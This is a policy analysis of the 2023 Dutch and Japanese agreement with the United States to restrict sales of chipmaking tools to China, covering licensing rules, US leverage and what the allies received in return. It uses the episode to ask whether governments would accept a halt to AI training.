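# Dutch and Japanese acceptance of US chip export controls, and what it predicts about a global halt to AI training

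## Chipmaking tools, the firms that sell them and export licensing before 2023

In January 2023, at the request of the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding with it to restrict sales of advanced chipmaking tools to China. Both countries are home to firms that lead the world market in some of these tools, and China was a leading market for those firms. The two governments' acceptance of this costly restriction bears on whether they would accept a costlier one, a halt to AI training.

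A training halt is an international agreement to stop training AI models above a set level of computing power or capability. It would apply to work inside each member country as well as to goods crossing its borders.

A government may accept a restriction because refusing looks worse and it loses little by complying. That is little evidence of whether it would accept a large loss. To judge how much the Dutch and Japanese governments were accepting in 2023, readers need to know what chipmaking tools do, who sells them, how export licences work, and how much the Dutch had already conceded in 2019.

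### The tools and their makers

Manufacturers build a chip in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Each layer takes three basic steps (van der Lugt, 2024, *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*). Deposition puts a thin film on the wafer, lithography prints the circuit pattern, and etching removes the parts of the film the design does not need. A factory repeats this cycle many times, with cleaning and inspection in between.

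Lithography limits how fine the pattern can be. A lithography machine shines light through a photomask, a transparent plate that carries the pattern, onto a light-sensitive coating called resist. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres (billionths of a metre), while the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 or 248 nanometres. The most capable DUV machines, called immersion machines, hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. "Dry" 193-nanometre machines rank next, followed by 248-nanometre machines and then i-line machines, which were already in wide use by the mid-1980s.

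These differences matter because the chips that train AI models need very large numbers of small, efficient transistors. The industry labels each generation of chips by a "node" in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. In 2021, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence judged chips at 16 nanometres and below the most useful for advanced AI. All the main manufacturers of chips below 10 nanometres rely on ASML's machines, according to *The European front of the war over microchips*, a study by the Warsaw research institute OSW.

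EUV and DUV immersion machines overlap in what they can make, however. A factory can make finer features with an immersion machine by printing a layer in several passes, a method called multiple patterning, though this takes longer and spoils more chips. The US was therefore likely to ask for more than a block on EUV. Van der Lugt reports that US officials later argued to the Dutch that Chinese firms could make advanced chips on DUV machines with the help of other tools, mostly American etching machines.

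Two Dutch and four Japanese firms recur in this history. ASML, which is Dutch, is the world's only seller of EUV machines and the main seller of DUV immersion machines. ASM International, the other Dutch firm, is separate from ASML and sells deposition tools, some of which lay down films one atom thick. Tokyo Electron has the widest range of the Japanese firms, selling machines that coat wafers with resist and develop it, as well as deposition, etching and cleaning tools. Nikon is ASML's only competitor in DUV immersion. Canon sells older types of lithography machine and a newer type that stamps the pattern on the wafer instead of projecting it. Screen specialises in wafer-cleaning tools.

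OSW estimates that the leading American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers together account for about 80 per cent of the world supply of chipmaking equipment of all types. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, by Gregory Allen and Emily Benson for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts the combined Dutch and Japanese share of the main lithography machines at more than 99 per cent in 2019. The three governments together could therefore close most of the market to China, but any one of them could reopen part of it.

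### Licences and the Wassenaar list

An export control is usually a licence requirement, not a ban. The government publishes a list of goods, and a firm that wants to sell a listed item abroad must apply for a licence and name the buyer. Officials grant or refuse the application, and each licence expires on a set date.

Two countries with identical control lists can let through very different amounts of trade, depending on how officials review licence applications. In "case by case" review, officials weigh each application on its own facts, which in US practice include the level of the technology, the customer and the seller's compliance plans. Under a "presumption of denial", they start from refusal, and the applicant has to show why its sale should be an exception. CSIS treats that standard as a ban in practice. Allen and Benson pointed out that the Dutch government might never publish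 a change from one standard to the other, so outsiders may not know which applies.

Before 2023 the Dutch and Japanese export control lists for chipmaking tools largely followed the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on which military and dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses) should need a licence. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, its members agreed on it in December 1995 as the successor to COCOM, through which Western states had restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. The group decides only what goes on the list, and each member decides whether to allow a given sale.

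The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual Use Goods and Technologies Munitions List* (2022) covers a lithography machine of the usual kind if it meets either of two conditions. Its light source has a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, or it can print features of 45 nanometres or less. The list also fixes the sum by which governments must work out the smallest feature:

smallest feature = 0.35 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

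The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. An EUV machine, at 13.5 nanometres, meets the wavelength condition. A DUV immersion machine does not, because it uses light of exactly 193 nanometres and the condition requires a shorter wavelength. It would need a numerical aperture of about 1.5 to meet the condition on feature size. The best immersion machines, which are the most capable DUV machines in the world, reach 1.35. This gives a smallest feature of 50 nanometres, five above the limit, so even these machines fell outside the list.

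The formula does not account for multiple patterning. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis has argued that immersion machines, and even some older ones, can print features below 45 nanometres this way. CSIS accepts that this may be possible in theory but doubts that a factory using only older tools could match its competitors on quantity, quality and price. A factory's inability to compete commercially is little reassurance to a government worried about military supply, and Washington did not rely on it.

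The obvious remedy was to amend the Wassenaar list, but Russia could block any amendment. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) explains that Wassenaar members decide by consensus, so each can veto changes to the lists, the rules and the membership. Russia, the target of extensive technology controls after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, had made clear that it would use its veto. The other members could not expel it, because CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* notes that the group has no procedure for expulsion and that any such decision would need a unanimous vote that included Russia. Even without a hostile member, adding a technology could take up to three years.

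A government that wanted to control DUV immersion machines therefore had to write its own rule and could not cite a decision by 42 states. This was legally simple in the Netherlands. EU law lets a member state require licences for unlisted goods in certain cases, such as when the goods may be used in nuclear weapons or missile programmes. CSIS concluded that where this condition holds, the Dutch cabinet could act without a vote in parliament or among the other EU governments. This helped the governing coalition, which had a thin majority.

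### The EUV licence of 2018

The first Dutch concession concerned a machine already on the Wassenaar list. In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, which press reports identified as SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* describes what happened next, based on accounts from people familiar with the US effort to stop the sale.

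US officials first looked for a way to block the sale under US law. US rules at the time covered a foreign-made product if US components made up more than 25 per cent of its value. The Commerce Department audited the EUV machine and, according to one of Reuters' sources, found that it fell short of the threshold. US officials therefore had to persuade the Dutch government to block the sale. Defence officials from the two countries met several times, including at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and January 2019. During a visit to the Netherlands in June 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop the sale. On 18 July, at the White House, US officials gave Rutte an intelligence report on the possible consequences of China acquiring the technology.

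The licence had expired on 30 June with no machine shipped. The ministry issued no renewal during the eight weeks in which it would normally have considered one. Accounts agree on the outcome but differ on when the Dutch decided. Van der Lugt puts the decision before the licence expired, while Reuters puts it shortly after the White House visit. Fortune (2024) attributed the block to US rules imposed in 2019, but the audit suggests that Washington had no legal authority over the machine and needed the Dutch to act.

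The Dutch government gave up little by accommodating the United States in 2019. It revoked nothing and announced no policy, and its spokespeople declined to discuss individual licences. The sale at stake was a single machine worth $150 million, although DutchNews.nl (2020) cited a newspaper report that ASML was counting on eventual Chinese EUV sales worth billions of euros. ASML lost future business but no existing trade, and it still expected its total sales to China to rise in 2020 because it could keep shipping older machines. The 2019 decision is therefore weak evidence that the Dutch were willing to bear costs, and better evidence that sustained attention from senior US officials could influence a Dutch licensing decision.

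### The US rules of 7 October 2022

Three years later the United States went much further with its own exporters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced limits on sales to China of advanced chips, of supercomputer parts and of the tools for making advanced chips. (The bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export licensing.) For factories in China, the rules applied above three thresholds:

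- logic chips, which do the calculating, of 16 or 14 nanometres or below and with non-planar transistors;
- DRAM, a short-term memory, of 18 nanometres or less;
- NAND flash, a long-term memory, with 128 layers or more.

Licence applications for Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial, while those for multinational companies' factories got case-by-case review. By CSIS's count, the rules also singled out 11 types of tool used only to make advanced chips, which no Chinese-owned factory could expect a licence to buy. SMIC's 14-nanometre plants could expect refusal for general-purpose US tools as well, but its 28-nanometre plants could still buy them. Soon after the announcement, the Commerce Department gave Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers one-year authorisations to keep equipping their plants in China.

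The 2022 US rule mostly did not cover Dutch and Japanese toolmakers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) extended US authority over foreign-made goods (the "foreign direct product" approach) to advanced chips, supercomputers and 28 named Chinese organisations, but not to chipmaking tools in general. It also required "U.S. persons" to obtain a licence before helping to ship or service even foreign tools for advanced Chinese factories, which constrained American staff at foreign firms. A Dutch or Japanese company could still sell a machine with little US content if it had other staff to ship and service it.

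This left Washington with two problems. The United States makes no competing lithography scanners, so its own rules could not control lithography, which Allen and Benson call the stronger chokepoint. And where American firms led, their withdrawal could lead to backfilling, in which one country's firms take over sales that another country has forbidden to its own. Dutch and Japanese companies had long avoided competing head-on with American toolmakers because the research would cost billions for a small share of the market. A Chinese market without American competitors might have made that research worth paying for. CSIS judged that China would probably need decades to replace the American tools on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Its paper shows no calculation behind either figure, though it is hard to dispute that such help would shorten the time.

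Washington acted alone first partly for speed, since Chinese firms were stockpiling tools. Allen and Benson add that it wanted to show it would not ask allies to bear costs it refused to bear itself. Van der Lugt doubts that the burden was even. By her account, the October rules at first left out etching tools, where US firms lead, and Washington added them only after Dutch companies complained. Governments deciding whether to join cared as much about whether other countries shared the costs as about how large their own would be.

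### Timeline, 2018 to December 2026

- 2018: The Dutch government licenses ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer.
- 30 June 2019: The licence expires unused, and the government does not renew it.
- 18 July 2019: US officials give Rutte an intelligence report on the EUV sale at the White House.
- 7 October 2022: The United States restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China.
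- January 2023: The Netherlands and Japan reach their understanding with the United States.
- 31 March 2023: Japan announces its licensing rules.
- 30 June 2023: The Dutch government publishes its licensing rules.
- 23 July 2023: The Japanese rules take effect.
- 1 August 2023: China begins to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use.
- 1 September 2023: The Dutch rules take effect.
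- October 2023: The United States cuts its 25 per cent content threshold to zero for some DUV machines.
- Late 2023: ASML cancels some DUV shipments to China at US request, weeks before its Dutch licences end, according to Capital Brief's *US pressured chip equipment provider to halt China exports*.
- April 2024: Washington presses the Dutch to stop ASML servicing machines already in China, Fortune reports.
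- 7 September 2024: The Netherlands expands its controls on chipmaking tools.
- 8 September 2024: Japan expands its controls on semiconductors and related equipment.
- 15 November 2025: An updated EU-wide control list with new semiconductor entries takes effect, according to Cooley's *EU Issues 2025 Update to Dual-Use Control List* (2025).
- April 2026: Members of the US Congress propose the MATCH Act, which would give allies 150 days to match US controls on chipmaking tools or have US rules applied to their firms.
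- 20 April 2026: The chair of the House China Committee urges the administration to curb ASML's DUV sales to China, in a letter described in Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026).
- Mid-2026: US officials ask ASML whether an EUV machine has reached China despite the controls, TechSpot reports.
- 14 September 2026: The European Commission adds EUV mask equipment and single-wafer cleaning tools to the EU list, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

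## How the United States pressed the Netherlands and Japan

Washington began asking for Dutch and Japanese help before it published the October 2022 rules. According to press reports, the US deputy commerce secretary, Don Graves, asked the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, on 1 June 2022 to ban sales of DUV machines to China. A member of the Dutch lower house asked the government about those reports in September. Schreinemacher replied in writing on 8 November that she could not discuss a confidential conversation, but she did not deny that it had happened (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt) aan de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, 2022).

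### Sixteen weeks of talks

The Biden administration first tried to work through international bodies. Van Gerven (2023), drawing on Politico's reporting, recounts in *US-Dutch ‘deal’ on export controls reeks of coercion* that it raised the matter in the EU-US Trade and Technology Council. That failed because the EU has no say over its members' national security. The administration then turned to the Wassenaar Arrangement, but the Dutch balked at an agreement that singled out China, leaving direct talks with each government as the remaining option.

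Alan Estevez, the US under secretary of commerce who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, said at a think-tank event on 27 October that he expected allies to match US controls on tools designed for logic chips of 14 nanometres and below, and on tools for memory chips past the US thresholds (CNAS, *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez*, 2022). Allies had kept telling him that the United States needed "skin in the game", and he presented the October rules as a down payment. A Bloomberg reporter asked how he would persuade the Dutch and Japanese to take similar losses without compensation. Estevez did not mention compensation in his reply, but said that China threatened them too and that Washington would share its threat information.

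Progress in the talks stalled after the United States went ahead alone, according to a November Bloomberg story in the trade journal AJOT. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, told American companies that month to expect the allies to take another six to nine months to join. She was more confident in public, saying on television, "I think you will see Japan and Netherlands follow our lead," as quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *US pressures Japan and Netherlands over China chip curbs* (2022).

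The Dutch minister Schreinemacher objected, telling the newspaper NRC on 18 November that the United States could not simply impose its rules on the Netherlands. Four days later, during question time (*Vragenuur*) in the Tweede Kamer, a member of parliament noted that a high-level American delegation had visited the week before and asked whether she was about to take a first step towards the United States. Schreinemacher answered that she saw any restriction as a Dutch judgement about Dutch national security. She would not hand the negotiation to the EU because, she said, the Netherlands would be worse off if it put DUV technology into a European basket and Europe ended up giving it away to the Americans. She plainly saw DUV as a bargaining asset as well as a security risk.

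The economics minister, Micky Adriaansens, was blunter, telling NRC in early December that the Netherlands would not follow the American example unquestioningly. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), she wanted the United States to offer something substantial in return for new restrictions.

The Japanese government said much less. In November the trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, would say only that Tokyo was discussing with Washington how to "respond appropriately" (Sevastopulo and Inagaki, *US Tries to Enlist Allies in Assault on China's Chip Industry*, 2022). Officials were asking Japanese industry which restrictions it could accept, and were watching what the EU and South Korea would do (The Diplomat, 2023). On 12 December Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, confirmed that talks with both countries were under way, while Bloomberg reported an agreement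 in principle. Nishimura responded that export controls had come up in a call with Raimondo but that he could not give details (Reuters, *U.S. consults with Japan, Netherlands on chip restrictions as China pushes back*, 2022).

President Biden then pressed both prime ministers for tighter controls in person, meeting Japan's Fumio Kishida in mid-January and Mark Rutte on 17 January, Fortune (2023) reported. Before leaving for Washington, Rutte told reporters that he did not feel pressured at all. He said the Netherlands was a world player in this field and would talk "from a position of sovereignty, self-confidence" (iTnews Asia, *Dutch PM Rutte denies US pressure over chip exports*). After the meeting he spoke only of "gradual progress", which CEPA read as a diplomat's phrase for disagreement.

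Ten days later, on Friday 27 January, security officials from the three countries concluded a deal in Washington. Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023) reported that the Dutch would stop ASML from selling at least some DUV immersion machines to China and that Japan would set similar limits on Nikon. People with knowledge of the deal told CSIS that it also included a promise not to sell China replacements for the restricted American tools. Some officials preferred to call it an "understanding" because details remained open. None of the three governments announced it, and Rutte had warned that day that any result might never become very visible.

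The understanding came much sooner than Raimondo had predicted. In early December a Dutch minister told a newspaper that the Netherlands would not blindly follow Washington, but eight weeks later it had agreed to much of what Washington wanted. The American legal position helps explain why it agreed.

### How US law reaches a foreign machine

US export rules can apply to a machine built abroad because of what is inside it or because of how its maker produced it. Accounts of these talks often conflate these two grounds.

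The first is the de minimis threshold. The exporter begins by adding up the value of the "controlled" American content in the machine. Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* define this as the US-origin items that would themselves need a licence, or a formal exception from one, to go to the machine's final destination. Other American parts do not count. The exporter then works out the share:

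US share = value of controlled US content ÷ value of the machine × 100

The usual threshold is 25 per cent for China and a stricter 10 per cent for a few other countries. US export rules apply to the machine only above the threshold.

A Dutch machine worth €60 million that contains €9 million of controlled American parts and software has a US share of 15 per cent. If the threshold for US control is 25 per cent, its maker needs no permission from Washington to sell it to a Chinese factory. The US government can bring that sale under its rules by changing its own regulations to lower the threshold to zero. The rules would then apply even if the machine contained only one controlled component, worth €60,000 or 0.1 per cent of its value.

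Even then, the seller needs a licence only if another part of the regulations requires one, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. The October 2022 rules required a licence for tools bound for advanced Chinese-owned factories.

The second route, the foreign direct product rule, applies regardless of the percentage, so it could cover a machine with no American parts. Such a rule names a class of goods and certain destinations or customers, and covers those goods if a firm made them with specified US technology or software, or in a plant with a major component that is itself a product of that technology. *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology* (Swanson, 2023) pointed out that the October 2022 version left out chipmaking tools. The threat during the talks was that Washington would extend the rule to them.

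Van Gerven describes the direct product rule as a threat hanging over the negotiations. In his account, the Dutch could promise to write their own controls, perhaps with a little room for manoeuvre, or see Washington block ASML's exports. He wrongly attributes the 25 per cent threshold to the direct product rule instead of the de minimis rule, but the error does not affect his argument, because either rule would have moved the decision from The Hague to Washington.

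Estevez came close to confirming that choice in public, in softer terms. He said at the CNAS event that if allies adopted similar controls, he would not need the direct product rule and would give them a carve-out, as the United States had done for countries that matched its controls on Russia. A Financial Times reporter asked whether he had told allies to reach agreement by a certain date or face the full rules. Estevez would not describe the discussions, but said that the United States did not enter them "in a coercive manner". His offer still implied a threat, since a carve-out matters only if the rule is coming. In December 2024, the United States applied the direct product rule to chipmaking tools and exempted the Netherlands and Japan.

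The threat also carried a risk for the United States, because firms that fear American rules have a reason to remove American parts from their products. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) reports that many companies made this point in their comments on the October 2022 controls. Estevez acknowledged the risk and said an agreement between governments would remove it. He also wanted to use the direct product rule sparingly. A Dutch or Japanese official could therefore reasonably have doubted that Washington would carry out the threat.

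### The zero threshold of October 2023

Nine months after the understanding, the United States used one of these tools against a country that had cooperated. The 2023 rule set a zero threshold for one category of lithography machine, effective 17 November. According to van der Lugt, it covered DUV machines older than those the Dutch government had decided in June to control. She calls the older machines ASML's cash cows because their sales pay for the research that keeps the company ahead.

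The rule does not name the Netherlands. In its current form, it applies to machines headed for the production of certain advanced chips, unless the exporting country has put the machine on its own control list. Japan did this in July 2023, according to a footnote to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis U.S. content*, so the zero threshold did not apply to Nikon's immersion machines. Among immersion machines, the Dutch list covered only the more advanced ones. The zero threshold therefore applied to the less advanced ones that the United States controlled and the Netherlands did not, and ASML had the most to lose.

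Van der Lugt regards this as the United States overruling a Dutch decision. The bureau defended it by saying that its security concerns were too urgent to wait for the Wassenaar Arrangement to act. Both descriptions may be accurate. Either way, the threat in the talks was real, and agreeing in January did not fully protect the Dutch from it.

### Components, defence and Ukraine

Washington could also cut off ASML's supply of American components. CEPA reports that during the earlier dispute over EUV, an American official lectured Dutch diplomats that "good allies" would not supply China with such machines. The official also pointed out that ASML could not do without some of these components and that US law allowed Washington to block them. This threat was more severe than the direct product rule, because without the parts ASML might have been unable to build machines for anyone, including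 chipmakers in the United States and Taiwan. That risk also made the threat less credible, and there is no sign that Washington repeated it in the talks of 2022 and 2023.

The Netherlands and Japan depend on the United States for defence, which gave Washington leverage without having to make a threat. The United States spent about 59 times as much on its armed forces as the Netherlands did in 2020, based on figures in *Small state influence in high stakes games* (van Veen, 2024), a master's thesis that traces Dutch ministers' statements. At his press conference on 13 January 2023, Rutte called the Netherlands the most transatlantic country in the EU because it understood how vital American military power was. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made the point more pressing. Two days later, Schreinemacher said on television that the Dutch would not just sign their name, but that she expected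 friendly talks because the partnership with America was about more than one company. Japan depends on American protection even more directly, with US forces on its soil and China as a neighbour, but no Japanese minister has publicly connected that dependence to the chip controls.

Van der Lugt goes further, writing that the US government "even put its support to Ukraine on the negotiation table". If true, this is the strongest evidence of coercion in the episode, since the Dutch regarded Ukraine's defence as part of their own. However, she gives no source, and there is no known corroboration. The two governments did discuss both subjects at the same meetings. On 17 January Rutte told Biden of Dutch plans to offer the Patriot air defence system to Ukraine, and the White House press secretary confirmed that the chip restrictions "did come up", according to International Business Times' *U.S.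 President Biden and Dutch Prime Minister Mark Rutte meet* (2023). A White House spokesman said the final talks in Washington had also covered aid to Ukraine.

A shared agenda does not show that one subject was a condition of the other. Swanson's and Bloomberg's accounts of the deal do not mention Ukraine, and neither does van Gerven, who was collecting evidence of American pressure and would have had good reason to include it. The one hint of a trade in contemporary reporting is of a trade in the opposite direction. According to DutchNews' *Rutte pledges Patriot missiles for Ukraine as war enters ‘crucial phase’* (2023), reporters asked Rutte whether Biden had agreed to any payback for the Dutch contribution to Ukraine, and he would not say. Van der Lugt's claim should carry little weight until someone who was present supports it.

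### Coercion or conviction

The ministers' public statements are a poor guide to whether the two governments gave in or agreed, because they had reasons to mislead in both directions. A prime minister who has given way to an ally will want to talk about sovereignty, as Rutte did. But a government that privately wants the controls may be glad to let China think the Americans forced it. Estevez said of the October rule on chips that some countries "like us to be the bad guy" because it gives them an out.

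The main evidence that the United States coerced the Netherlands is timing. Van Veen found that every change in Dutch policy followed an American change or request. The clearest example is DUV machines, which the Wassenaar members had taken off the control list in 2014 because the technology was no longer cutting edge. The Dutch government made no public move to restrict them again until the United States asked. Two ministers then spent the autumn of 2022 explaining why the Netherlands would not copy the American rules. They may have been bargaining, as Adriaansens more or less said, but ministers who were already convinced of the danger would have been unlikely to ask for something in return for dealing with it.

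The best evidence of Dutch conviction is an internal analysis from October 2020, in which the defence ministry advised the foreign ministry against exporting advanced chip technology to China. The analysis became public in January 2023 through an open-government request. As van Veen summarises it, the ministry thought that two EUV machines would help China expand its production of advanced chips and build an independent industry. It also thought that China could use the chips in target recognition, missile navigation and autonomous systems, and might pass the weapons on to other states. NATO members would then find it harder to defend themselves.

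This analysis is better evidence than anything Rutte or Schreinemacher said on television, but it concerned EUV and came more than a year after the EUV licence had lapsed. The ministry also relied partly on American information and noted that the United States, its "most important strategic security partner", had urgently asked for a refusal. Dutch officials may have sincerely believed the argument but learned it from Washington.

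Rutte's February 2023 newspaper article, which said "I cannot see how this will be China's century", also suggests conviction, and CSIS cites it as a sign of growing European confidence in the United States. But Gordon (2023), in *‘I cannot see how this will be China’s century’*, noted that it appeared after the Netherlands had backed the controls, when Rutte gave up nothing by praising America. Schreinemacher's March letter announcing the controls gave three aims, and two of them, avoiding dependence and keeping the Dutch technological lead, were at least as much about economics as about weapons.

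The Japanese evidence is thinner on both sides. Japan faced the same threat of American rules, and Biden lobbied its prime minister in person. Its firms had a lot at stake. Reuters put China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales of chipmaking equipment at 26 per cent in the year to March 2022, which comes to roughly 500 billion yen. The Japanese government asked its industry what it could bear and waited to see what South Korea would do, which suggests it was not in a hurry to act on its own fears. The United States kept using the threat. Bits&Chips reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a later head of the US export control bureau, threatened unilateral action if countries including Japan and the Netherlands did not cooperate, and the MATCH Act of 2026 would write a similar threat into law.

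There are also signs that Tokyo needed less persuading. Estevez said that countries in China's neighbourhood understood the threat, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. A parliamentary question to Schreinemacher in September 2022 described the proposed ban on DUV sales as one that Japan supported, which would place Japanese agreement before the October rules. But this was a politician's passing remark, and her answer neither confirmed nor corrected it. Japan's later controls are stronger evidence, because they covered the immersion machines that the Dutch list left out and applied to every destination. A government that wanted to do the minimum would probably have stopped where the Dutch did. Tokyo may also have been trying to protect itself from American rules, and if so, it succeeded.

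On balance, coercion explains the Dutch decision on DUV better than conviction does, although Dutch officials had real worries about EUV. Conviction probably played a larger part in Japan's decision, but the Japanese government disclosed so little that this is closer to an informed guess than a finding.

### When a government accepts

The two explanations are not rivals in the sense that one must be wrong. A government can add up its fear of American rules and its own security worries, and accept when the total is large enough. A simple condition expresses this. A government accepts if

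c < q·d + a + s

Here c is the cost of the country's own controls, q is the chance that Washington will impose its rules after a refusal, and d is the cost to the country if it does. The term a is the other damage that refusing would do to the alliance, and s is the security the government gains by accepting. Pressure is measured by q·d and a, and conviction by s.

Suppose that its own controls would cost a country €1.0 billion (c). American rules would cost it €1.5 billion (d), because they would reach older machines and leave the licensing decisions to US officials. The government puts the chance of their coming at 0.6 (q). Refusing then has an expected cost of 0.6 × €1.5 billion, or €0.9 billion, before anyone has thought about the alliance or about China's army. To tip the decision, a and s together need exceed only €0.1 billion. These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends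 on q:

| Chance of US rules after a refusal (q) | Expected cost of those rules (q·d) | What a and s together must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | €0 | €1.0 billion |
| 0.3 | €0.45 billion | €0.55 billion |
| 0.6 | €0.9 billion | €0.1 billion |
| 0.7 | €1.05 billion | nothing |

Accepting the controls proves only the minimum the country was willing to pay for security or for the alliance, and that minimum falls as the American threat becomes more believable. The country may have been willing to pay much more. If the controls cost €1.0 billion and there was no threat, acceptance proves that the country was willing to pay at least €1.0 billion. If the threat's credibility was 0.6, acceptance proves a willingness to pay only €0.1 billion. Above two-thirds, it doesn't prove any willingness to pay, since even a government that cared about neither security nor the alliance would have accepted.

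The headline cost was doubtful even at the time. ASML had sold about €2 billion of its older equipment to China in 2021, and it said the new US rules could affect a third of that. It could not meet all the demand for its machines, and in November 2022 it said it could sell the Chinese share of its order backlog to other customers. The day after the deal, ASML (2023) announced that it did not expect the measures to have a material effect on its financial outlook for that year. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* reports that Nishimura, in Tokyo, argued that the impact on Japanese companies would be limited. If ministers believed these forecasts, they expected c to be small, and it took even less fear or conviction to exceed it.

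The condition omits the risk that Washington will impose further rules on a country that has already accepted, as the Dutch discovered in October 2023. If a government expects a 0.3 chance of extra rules costing €0.5 billion, accepting carries an additional expected cost of €0.15 billion, so in the example a and s must exceed €0.25 billion instead of €0.1 billion. A government that had learned of this risk would want firmer assurances before agreeing again.

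## What the two governments obtained in return

The three governments never published their understanding, so outsiders have to piece together what the Netherlands and Japan got in return. Two assurances appear in officials' public remarks and American rules. Three more come from press reports and people with knowledge of the talks, and analysts inferred a sixth from a decision the United States made during the talks.

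| What the allies obtained | The worry it met | Evidence that it was part of the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| The US restricted its own firms first and more widely | Bearing the cost alone | Public record |
| Exemption from the US foreign direct product rule | Losing control of export licences to Washington | Public record |
| No backfilling | Losing Chinese customers to foreign rivals | Reported |
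| Secrecy and country-neutral wording | Chinese retaliation | Reported, though the wording is public |
| Controls must not worsen the chip shortage | Scarce supplies of ordinary chips | Reported |
| A US listing of the Chinese lithography firm SMEE | A future Chinese rival | Inferred |

### Assurances on the public record

The October 2022 rules met the allies' demand that the United States take losses of its own. CSIS says they covered components and technical advice as well as complete tools. Chinese sales at Applied Materials, the largest American toolmaker, fell to 27 per cent of revenue in its 2023 financial year, according to AJOT's *ASML’s China Sales Surged Despite Secret Dutch Deal With US*. China's share of Lam Research's revenue fell from a peak above 35 per cent to about a quarter, while ASML's sales to China rose. Applied's Chinese sales had also fallen the year before, so the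 rules do not explain the whole decline.

ASML still thought the burden was unfair. CEPA's *Dutch Dilemma* reports that ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, accused American companies of stepping in after 2019 to replace its sales in China. No American firm makes lithography scanners, so Wennink may have meant that Chinese factories spent the money on other kinds of American tools.

The complaint that the October rules at first left out etching tools is more specific, but van der Lugt cites no source for it. The rules partly support her. All 11 types of tool they singled out were deposition tools, so American firms could still sell etchers to Chinese factories that made only older chips. That gap mattered to the Dutch because Washington's case against DUV sales rested partly on what such etchers could do. Washington added etching tools to its list in October 2023. Dutch pressure may have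 contributed, but so would routine work to close gaps in the rules.

The other assurance on the record is the exemption from the foreign direct product rule. Estevez offered it in October 2022 to allies that adopted similar controls, and Japanese exporters wanted it badly. On 17 January 2023, ten days before the deal, the Center for Information on Security Trade Control (CISTEC), a Japanese body that speaks for exporters, sent the US Commerce Department its *Public Comments Regarding Areas and Priorities for U.S. and Japan Export Control* (2023). CISTEC asked Washington to exempt countries that took similar measures. Its members found the rule hard to understand and the penalties severe. They also had trouble getting their own government to protect them from foreign pressure when they were obeying an American rule.

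The exemption came almost two years later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It extended the direct product rule to specified advanced tools bound for China, including any that contain even one chip made with certain US technology. The bureau presumes that every chip has passed through at least one qualifying American tool, so in practice the rule covers nearly every modern machine.

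The seller then needs a US licence unless it is located in a country listed in the regulations, such as the Netherlands or Japan, or in one that has adopted equivalent controls on the same tools. Neither exclusion applies if the seller's ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

A Dutch company shipping a covered tool from the Netherlands therefore applies for a licence only from the Dutch government, while a South Korean company shipping the same tool from South Korea must apply to Washington until its own government adopts equivalent controls. The exclusion depends on where the seller is located, so a Dutch group's subsidiary selling from Malaysia would not qualify through its parent. A companion rule covers a wider range of tools bound for certain Chinese organisations, initially 16, and it also largely exempts the listed countries.

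Share prices roughly indicate what the exemption was worth. In July 2024, after Bloomberg reported that Washington was considering using the rule against the two countries' firms, Tokyo Electron's shares fell 7.5 per cent and ASML's fell 11 per cent. CEPA put ASML's loss of market value that day at $46.7 billion. The shares recovered after reports that both countries might be exempt. Investors were reacting to tougher controls in general as well as to who would issue the licences, so the figure is at best an upper bound.

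The exemption also required something in return. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) expected Japan and the Netherlands to announce further controls within weeks in exchange for it, and the Dutch did so in January 2025. The bureau said it spared the listed countries because they belong to multilateral control regimes and have the legal authority to control the tools. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* describes the arrangement more sceptically, as a conditional favour. Rhodium thought Washington could revoke Germany's exemption if Berlin did not match the new list, and that Japanese and Dutch suppliers faced the same expectation. Kessler's later threat of unilateral action supports that reading.

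### Assurances reported from the talks

The Dutch and Japanese promise not to backfill, which sources confirmed to CSIS, protected American companies. Emily Benson of CSIS told Swanson that both governments also feared that foreign competitors would replace their own companies in China, and that those companies could lose their technological edge over time.

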